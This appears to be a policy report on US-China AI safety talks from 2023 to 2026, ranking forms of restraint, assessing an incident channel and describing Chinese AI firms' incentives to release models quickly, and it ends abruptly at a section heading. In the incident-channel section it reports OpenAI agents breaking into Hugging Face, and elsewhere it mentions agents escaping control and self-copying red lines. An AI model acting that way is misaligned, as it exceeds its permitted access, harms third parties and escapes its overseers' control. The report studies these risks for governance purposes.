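# US-China AI Safety Talks and the Commercial Incentives of Chinese AI Companies

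## What would count as restraint, and why it might fail

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about the dangers. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping approved a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a line for warning each other of serious incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised closer cooperation, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chinese developers kept releasing models, including Zhipu's GLM-5.4 four days after the Shenzhen meeting. The acceleration is uneven, though. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation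 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, people familiar with Zhipu and its rival Moonshot describe delays and blame American chip rules and tighter defences against copying. Whether such talks can produce limits that companies must obey, when Chinese companies profit from moving fast, depends largely on what counts as a limit.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best Chinese models are near that level but behind the best American ones. Artificial Analysis, a firm that scores models across many benchmarks, gave the best public American model 65 points in late November 2026 and the best Chinese one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article's estimates of the lag range from three to nine months. A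 capability ceiling at the level of today's best American model would therefore stop American companies immediately and Chinese companies only some months later.

Compute means the chips and processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. The United States limits China's supply through export controls, which ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China or require a licence for them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Since 19 November, another rule has required licences when Chinese companies rent large amounts of compute in data centres outside the United States. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

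Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. A developer cannot recall such a model once copies are in circulation, so a safety check after release is too late. The American developer Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It attributed the exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. According to The Business Times, Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation.

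Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI, for example through help with biological or large cyber attacks, or through loss of human control. The two governments assess these risks differently, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* shows in its survey of the agencies on both sides. The September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework publicly lists cyber misuse, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as risks, and grades them. An American executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark, mostly of cyber capability, to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Negotiators who wanted a joint limit on dangerous models would first have to reconcile China's public list with the classified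 American benchmark.

### Talks, promises and binding restraint

A dialogue commits governments to little more than meeting. In a political commitment, leaders state publicly what they will do, but nobody checks compliance or penalizes a breach. In Lima in November 2024, for example, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* treats this as the first statement of its kind between the two leaders. Binding restraint goes further by setting a limit that companies must obey, backed by checks and penalties.

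Restraint is binding in this sense if an obligation forces a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco to change its plans. The two governments could achieve this without a treaty by each adopting a domestic licensing rule worded to match the other's. They could also sign a treaty that has no effect on any company. A delay caused only by shortages does not count as binding restraint. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and has not done so, but a company that is short of chips and training data will resume its old pace when it finds more of either.

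Who attends the talks also matters. Official talks (Track 1) bring together serving officials who can commit their governments. The dialogue that Trump and Xi approved in September is official. Washington named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using a term that the White House says both leaders had agreed on, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue, and this report uses "SI Dialogue". Semi-official talks (Track 1.5) mix officials with scholars and business people. One series met in Beijing on 25 August 2026, with Chinese agencies and think tanks on one side and the Asia Society among the American participants, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). In unofficial talks (Track 2), everyone attends in a private capacity. Semi-official and unofficial meetings can continue when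 governments stop speaking, and there was no official AI dialogue for more than two years after May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. However, no participant in semi-official or unofficial meetings can impose a rule on a company.

### Five levels of restraint

Commitments about the development of AI differ in how much freedom they take from a developer. From weakest to strongest, they are:

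1. Exchange of views. Each government tells the other how it sees the dangers, for instance by comparing assessments of AI agents that act outside their instructions. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told the American broadcaster VOA that such a conversation was the most realistic goal in the short term.

2. Incident notification. One government warns the other when an AI system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The incident channel from the September summit belongs at this level, although the White House announced it without a start date and without specifying which incidents it covers, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out.

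3. Shared testing standards. Both countries run the same tests and agree on how to read the results, for example on whether a model gives usable help in making a biological weapon. Bessent expects the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That falls somewhat short of a shared standard, since governments can swap methods and each go on using its own.

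4. Conditions on release. A company may not publish or sell a model until it has met a requirement. China has a domestic version, a filing system that obliges developers of large language models to undergo security assessments. The American version is voluntary: the June order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. A bilateral version might forbid companies in either country to publish the weights of any model that fails the biological test.

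5. Limits on training. A company may not build certain models at all, or may build them only up to a given size. A ceiling on the compute that any developer may spend on one training run would be an example. The new American rule on rented compute gives an idea of how officials might write such a threshold, but it is an export control that one country applies to the other's companies, and American developers face no equivalent.

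Even the second level requires something of companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Such a reporting duty could be binding, with fines for failing to report, and still leave a company free to decide what to train and when to release it. The commercial cost rises sharply at the fourth level, where the company loses control of its launch dates, and again at the fifth, where it may lose the product.

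This ranking does not cover limits on use. Bessent reported after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Such a rule constrains commanders, if the armed forces keep it, but does not prevent any company from training a stronger model. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and insisted in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead. Agreement on use may come more easily because it does not restrict development, and it is weak evidence that agreement on development will follow.

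### The companies and the agencies

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading frontier AI developers in the United States with a changing group of dozens in China. Eight Chinese developers come up repeatedly below. Four are large companies with other businesses: Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing), ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent (messaging and games) and Xiaomi (phones and cars). The other four, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, are younger firms built around AI models. DeepSeek became widely known in early 2025, when its success wiped about $1 trillion off the value of American technology shares. Moonshot makes the Kimi models and prefers to rent its compute abroad, while Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, makes the GLM series. A long pause in model development would hurt one part of Tencent's business but could put a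 firm like Moonshot out of business.

Three more well-known Chinese technology companies from other sectors have started building language models. In *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa likened this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash doing the same in the United States. An agreement that covered only the established developers would soon leave out newer ones.

Several government bodies share the work. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, data and algorithms, and runs the filing system for AI services. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, steers investment and computing infrastructure. The science, foreign, police and state security ministries also have roles. Asia Society concludes that no single body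 both specialises in evaluating frontier risk and has authority across these fields. China's nearest counterpart to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main testing body, is CnAISDA, a network of institutes. CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do.

Trade negotiators are handling the talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who oversees finance and trade negotiations with the United States, led the Chinese delegation that met Bessent in New York on 20 September, according to China Economic Net's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026). This gives the subject senior attention, but the negotiators may not control the institutions that would have to carry out a deal. Asia Society sees this problem on both sides: Bessent's Treasury has little tradition of AI policy, and CAISI can test a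 model but cannot stop its release.

### The pessimistic argument

VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. Trump gave a short version of the reasoning in May, when he said it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". The full argument has five premises, and we can say in advance what would refute each one.

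1. Restraint must reach the companies that train models. They hold the models and employ the people who know how to build them, so a promise between governments changes nothing until companies act on it. The premise would fail if controls on chipmakers and data-centre operators could prevent dangerous training without any cooperation from developers.

2. Chinese companies gain by not restraining themselves. Speed brings them users and investors, and a firm that waits has dozens of domestic rivals ready to take its place. Companies that held back a model on safety grounds and lost nothing by it would count against this premise. So would Chinese companies that lobbied for a common rule, because a developer that would suffer from stopping alone may lose little when its competitors have to stop as well.

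3. Beijing shares that interest or will not override it. China's Foreign Ministry has dismissed calls from American technology leaders to pace AI development as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Yet Xi urged both countries in Shenzhen to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, by the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The evidence to look for is a case in which Chinese authorities delayed or withdrew a commercially valuable model because of catastrophic risk, as opposed to its political content.

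4. Washington will not restrain its own companies either. At the Shenzhen summit Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported, and on the same day he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "reasonable rules", according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. Fear of China also works as a standing argument against American regulation, which Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, calls the "but China" bundle. An American law that let an agency block a release or a training run would refute the premise, and so would a formal offer to accept any limit that China accepted too.

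5. Cheating could not be detected in time. "In time" means before the cheater has gained an advantage that the other side cannot recover. If American developers lead by six months, say, a secret Chinese training run that stayed hidden for longer could cost them the lead. A means of verification (a way for each party to check that the other keeps the agreement) that exposed forbidden training within weeks, and that both governments would tolerate on their own soil, would answer this.

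If all five hold, talks yield communication at most: exchanges of views, warnings about incidents and perhaps some notes on testing.

The argument is harder to defeat than its five doubtful premises might suggest. If Beijing will not hold its companies back, American concessions alone cannot produce mutual restraint. The same is true in reverse if Washington refuses, and even two willing governments would hesitate to sign an agreement that neither could verify. A defender of the talks therefore has to answer the third, fourth and fifth premises together, because any one of them is enough for the pessimist's case. The profit motive matters less than it first appears to, because a government can overrule companies that gain from speed. The second premise mainly explains why Beijing might prefer not to overrule them.

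The problem with the pessimist's argument is that each premise may be true of one level of restraint and false of another. For example, a ceiling on training compute would require intrusive checks on data centres, while a ban on publishing the weights of certain models would be far easier to police because open releases are public.

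## What the talks have produced since 2023

Seven official exchanges between November 2023 and November 2026 produced a public result on AI, or at least one side's claim of one. None of these results requires a company to do anything. The highest level they reach on the five-level scale is incident notification. The two governments have agreed to open a channel for it but have not announced that it works.

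| Exchange | What came out of it on AI | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Plan for government talks | A promise of level 1 |
| Geneva, May 2024 | One meeting, no joint statement | 1 |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | None (a limit on use) |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Plan for a government dialogue | A promise of level 1 |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Talks on AI within a trade round; American proposal for incident alerts | 1 |
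| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | SI Dialogue and incident channel | 1, with a promise of level 2 |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Undefined "minimum guardrails"; spoken understanding on military AI | 1, plus a limit on use |

### From Woodside to Beijing

Biden and Xi met at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, in November 2023. China Daily (2023) reported that they pledged to start intergovernmental talks on AI and made promises on counternarcotics, climate change and military contacts. The two official accounts differed in emphasis. The White House wrote that the leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems", while Beijing only listed AI among several subjects for cooperation (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). Neither government made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover.

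The first session took another six months to arrange. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced it as part of a five-point consensus, reported by the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. American officials said afterwards they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Export controls were thus part of the safety talks from the first day, and Beijing has continued to raise them.

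The Lima statement of November 2024, which calls for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, is the most specific commitment from the talks because it is clear what would violate it. But neither government had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The official dialogue lapsed after the statement.

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 revived the government dialogue on AI, though only as an intention. On 19 May, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in reply to a question that the two presidents had agreed to hold one, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". Stan (2026) was less impressed, noting in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round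 two* that the leaders had discussed guardrails but signed nothing. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford collection of comments on the visit, specialists analysed what the editors called the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

When Reuters reported in July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that Beijing was getting ahead, according to Asia Times (2026). They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever the talks produced.

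### A place on the trade agenda

The meeting between Bessent and He Lifeng in New York on 20 September was a round of trade consultations. The official Chinese report, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reproduced, gave AI a single sentence at the end. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry added a little more four days later. He called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, with He and Bessent as the lead officials, and said that the follow-up would also run through that mechanism, as World Journal's *美中經貿磋商達多項共識 就AI首次對話* reported. He did not say what the two sides had agreed. ("First" here means first under this mechanism, since Geneva came earlier.)

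Bessent was more forthcoming. According to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, he told reporters that the dialogue now existed, that it might meet again in two months, and that the United States had proposed a system of notification for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. He said future sessions could cover protocols for AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists both topics. They are sensible choices for a first agenda because neither government gains when a criminal group acquires such a capability.

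In Geneva, the Chinese Foreign Ministry led for Beijing, and staff from the National Security Council and the State Department led for Washington. Trade officials now host the talks, which gives AI the attention of two people who can reach their presidents quickly but also ties it to the tariff dispute. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, and the presidents did not extend it in Shenzhen. Less than a week after Trump returned home, his administration proposed a 20% tariff on Chinese goods and threatened to double it if trade negotiations fail, according to the Hong Kong outlet HK01. If those negotiations collapse, the AI talks could lose their venue.

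It is unclear which Chinese ministry is responsible for the AI talks. The commerce ministry treated the follow-up as a trade matter, while Guo, speaking for the Foreign Ministry after the September summit, referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Both may mean the same meetings, but US officials would want to know which ministry to contact.

### The September texts compared

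Each government published its own account of the Washington summit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both, and they match almost phrase for phrase, so officials probably worked from a shared draft. Both give the purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and include an agreement to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

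The two governments' texts still differ. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese State Council wrote that they agreed on establishing it. Each text also uses its own government's name for the technology. Washington uses "SI" as a synonym for AI, though "SI incidents" could in principle mean only accidents with the most advanced systems. China's Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but this falls short of adopting it.

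The third difference is the date. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested that the American phrase referred to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. That reading fits the word "exchange" well enough. It fits the Chinese text less well, because Xinhua's version says the next *duihua* will take place in November, and *duihua* is also the word used in the dialogue's name. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) translates *duihua* here as "round". A Chinese reader would expect a meeting of officials.

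Both governments' omissions are more important than any of these differences. Neither government defined an incident, named an agency to run the channel, or promised to use it. They agreed that a line should exist, but either could stay silent during a serious accident without violating the published wording. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would tell the other. Separately, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It could help in an emergency involving AI, but neither government presented it as part of the AI dialogue.

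The leaders' comments that week discouraged any broader reading of the agreement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that on the morning of the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Hours later Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. After Xi had left, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and added, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to the Associated Press report *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. The American statements are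 consistent with the agreement, but they show that the American side thought it had conceded little.

### Shenzhen and the missing November session

Expectations rose again in October, when officials on both sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a cordial meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but lists AI chips and export controls among the disputes the presidents left open. The United States had tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting.

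Two claims about AI came out of Shenzhen, and both rest on little evidence. The first is that the presidents agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a short item from a financial news aggregator. The item also reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but without going into a specific definition. A guardrail could be anything from a hotline to a ban on certain models. Until one of the governments specifies what the phrase means, it adds nothing to what the two sides agreed in September, and it belongs at the first level.

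The second claim is Bessent's statement that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA reported that neither side included this in a written statement after the talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account includes a general call for human control of AI but nothing about limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have given an assurance during the talks that his ministry preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific one.

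Even if both presidents meant exactly what Bessent reported, the understanding needs much more work before anyone could apply it. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. A single approval at the start would fit Bessent's description but still let software choose every target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to decide faster than an opponent. He fears that, without clear limits, commanders on either side could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. By this reasoning, the understanding is weakest in wartime, which is when the presidents intended it to apply. The Lima statement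 was narrower but had the advantage of being in writing.

By early December, there was no public sign that officials had met separately for the dialogue session due in November. Washington could reasonably argue, under its own wording, that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen met the commitment. Beijing's wording makes that harder to argue, but Beijing has not publicly complained. Diplomats often miss dates, and doing so is a minor failure in itself. But the first level requires only a meeting, and this would have been the first regular session after the leaders approved the dialogue.

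The next opportunity is the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, in Miami on 14–15 December. HK01 expects Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. The G20 itself is unlikely to agree on limits on AI while the US holds its presidency, because Washington has asked the group not to govern the technology.

### What an incident channel needs in order to work

The incident channel is the only result so far that could change what anyone does day to day. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. He listed designated points of contact, a classification of incidents and procedures for emergency communication as its components. These would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early, when the greatest danger is that one of them mistakes an accident for an attack.

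Paul Triolo puts domestic reporting duties first because officials cannot pass on a warning they have not received. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows why these duties matter. About 700 OpenAI agents broke into the platform. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For about a week, then, the American government could not have learned from OpenAI that an American system was behind the attack. To close that gap, a reporting law would have to cover suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones, and probably oblige victims as well as developers to report.

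If the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead, Chinese investigators would have seen a large, coordinated intrusion from American infrastructure and had good reason to suspect an American agency. A call from Washington on the first day could have helped even if the caller knew only that the US government had not ordered the attack, since technical details could follow later. In such a case, the channel's value depends on how quickly the call comes and whether the listener believes the caller.

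The threshold for using the line is harder to settle. Washington's proposal refers to incidents that could threaten national security, which excludes many others. Kyle Chan's hospital example might or might not qualify, depending on the size of the hospital and who is judging. A low threshold would overwhelm the duty officers with routine cyber incidents, but if it were set high, the line might go unused for years and staff could forget how to operate it.

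Governments may also disagree about what counts as an incident. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Lim and Kok. Beijing called the accusation groundless. If Washington used the incident channel to protest distillation, Beijing would soon treat calls on it as another form of commercial pressure. The safest definition would probably require physical or digital damage, or loss of control over a system, and leave intellectual property disputes to trade negotiators.

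An AI channel also depends on who staffs it. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. For an AI channel to work, the official at the other end needs permission to answer and to say something useful, as well as quick access to people who can read a system's logs and judge whether a model acted on instructions. Some of those people work at CAISI and at the member institutes of its Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA. Neither government has announced that these experts will take part.

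Secrecy may be the hardest problem to solve. A useful warning describes how an AI system got into a network, which could help someone repeat the attack or reveal what an unreleased model can do. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former officials argued for talks in July because they give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. One way round this is a fixed minimum report that gives the time, the kind of system affected, whether the behaviour was intended and what the sender is doing to stop it. The report could leave out model names and methods. Both sides would learn less from such reports, but they might actually complete them.

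None of this requires much trust between the two governments, and competent officials could do all of it. But most of the work is domestic and involves setting reporting rules for companies that the talks have so far left out. Lim and Kok identify the private sector's absence as a key gap.

### The multilateral and unofficial routes

Other bodies have discussed frontier AI over the same period, often with more countries taking part. They have no more power to bind anyone than the US-China talks do, except for one body whose greater power exists only in theory.

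The international AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made voluntary pledges, with no penalty for breaking them. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement but the United States refused. Because attendance is voluntary and each host sets a new theme, the summits can spread ideas and bring testing institutes into contact, but they cannot hold a country to a limit.

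The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes assessments of the evidence, but its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments and others a place to discuss those assessments. Neither body can issue orders. The panel could still help with the third level, because countries that accept the same account of a danger will find it easier to accept the same test for it.

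The exception is the Security Council, whose decisions can bind every member state. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed it on 23 September. According to Roytburg, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for governments to verify each other's commitments and then a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. But the United States and China each hold a veto, so the Council could impose a limit on frontier development only if both already wanted one. At the same session, Pakistan warned that measures "pursued in the name of safety" must not become a means of denying technology to others. Roytburg reads this as a complaint about the American chip controls.

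China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2026. It has 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says China pitches it to developing countries as a way to share AI and avoid dependence on a few American companies. Any safety rules its members adopted would not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. They could in principle apply to Chinese developers, but Beijing can already regulate those without the agreement of 28 other governments. The organization's importance for AI safety talks is mostly diplomatic, because it gives Beijing a forum where it sets the agenda and strengthens its claim to speak for countries that want access to the technology.

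Beijing also wants the UN at the centre of global rules, while Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control". This disagreement showed at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, where Xi suggested coordinated AI governance and Trump opposed it (Singh, 2026, *Shenzhen APEC*). APEC works by consensus and its commitments are voluntary, so the members settled on wording that in Singh's view hid the disagreement. If the two governments cannot agree on which forum should write the rules, their bilateral talks are the only place left where both are willing to meet, even with a limited agenda.

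Britain hopes to find a way between the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham takes over the G20 presidency in Miami and wants a "pact" on common AI standards by the group's summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico, he is expected to avoid substantial moves in Miami and begin private talks instead. One person familiar with the discussions compared the idea to a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could produce shared tests among middle powers, but the plan needs American and Chinese approval to achieve its purpose. It therefore faces the same obstacle as the bilateral talks and has to satisfy more parties.

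Scientists have gone further in writing. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series that began in Britain in October 2023, brings together leading researchers from China and the West. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Taking such red lines seriously would require the fourth or fifth level of restraint. But the participants sign only as individuals and bind nobody else.

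Policy specialists and business figures have a similar forum in an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy. The *Consensus Agreement* published by the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025) records that participants from both countries discussed semiconductors, AI and proposals for more contact between the governments, and made recommendations to both. Within a year the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue and an incident channel. The Hugging Face attack and the other alarms of the summer gave officials stronger reasons to do so, so the agreement is weak evidence that the unofficial meetings influenced them. Unofficial meetings are useful mainly because they prepare language and personal contacts that officials can use when they are ready.

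### Whether talks at this level are worth having

Three years of evidence support Chris McGuire's view that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can produce. The governments took six months to arrange one meeting, then stopped for more than two years. There is no public sign that the revived dialogue has met since the leaders approved it. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore supports the notification system, which he calls "easily within reach", but concludes that "little will change" in the competition itself. He told Lim and Kok that companies on both sides will keep pressing for an advantage.

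This record is weaker evidence than it seems of what is possible, though, because official negotiators have spent very little time on AI: one meeting in Geneva, part of a trade round in New York and some portion of several summits. No public account mentions either side proposing conditions on releasing models or limits on training them, so such limits appear never to have been negotiated at all. A sceptic can fairly answer that the governments left them off the agenda because they did not want them. Trump's remarks in September support that answer for the American side. The Chinese side has been more willing to speak of control in general terms, which commits it to little as long as Washington refuses to discuss anything specific.

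Supporters of the talks mostly make a narrower claim. The former officials whose views Chow reports want information about Chinese AI, even if no agreement ever follows. Chan and Triolo are concerned about accidents that two hostile governments might misunderstand. Neither argument depends on slowing any company down, so the companies' interest in speed doesn't undermine either one.

Supporters of the talks disagree about whether trust must come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that "substance will come only after mutual trust is built" and that later meetings could turn to harder subjects such as AI weapons and distillation. Sun thinks the notification mechanism does not need strategic trust first, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. Sun has the better case on incident notification, since the United States and the Soviet Union trusted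 each other very little when they opened their hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. It is much less certain that a working alert system would lead to limits on development, because a government can welcome a warning about a runaway agent and still want its own companies to build the next agent first.

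## What Chinese AI companies gain by moving fast

A strong new model can bring a Chinese developer customers within days and investors within weeks. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Two days later it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had almost exhausted its computing capacity, according to Financial Express' *Kimi K3 boom puts Moonshot AI on track for $50 billion IPO*. Daily sales rose at least sixfold. A funding round that had aimed for $1 billion to $2 billion raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). By the autumn, another round had valued the company at about $50 billion.

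### How a release turns into funding

These gains reinforce each other. A strong model raises sales and the price investors will pay for shares, and the company spends the investors' money on compute to train the next model. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from $200 million in April to $300 million in June and $1 billion by the autumn. The company plans to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. If Moonshot had delayed K3 by six months for safety testing, it would have approached investors in the listing with much lower sales and no new flagship model.

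DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026 and relied on money from founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. It then sought outside funding to pay for computing capacity and better staff benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. Its second funding round raised a final total of 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic* had put the round at about $12 billion. In July, a filing by an indirect investor had implied a valuation of 351 billion yuan.

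DeepSeek's investors have little power to hurry it. Most first-round investors had to accept a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. Liang can therefore delay a model more easily than the head of a publicly traded company can. That may change, since DeepSeek is aiming for a Shanghai listing early in 2027, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*.

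The reward for a good model can also fade quickly. Zhipu sold shares at HK$116.20 in its January listing. After it released GLM-5.2 in June, the price touched HK$2,980 and the company's value passed HK$1 trillion (about $130 billion). By the end of August the price had fallen to HK$1,195, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期*, in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, linked the fall to stronger rivals such as Kimi K3. Zhipu took advantage of the rise by completing a sale of new shares three weeks after the peak, which it announced in *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) under its English name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology. A company that releases a model a month after its rivals may miss such a chance to raise money.

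### Losses at Zhipu and MiniMax

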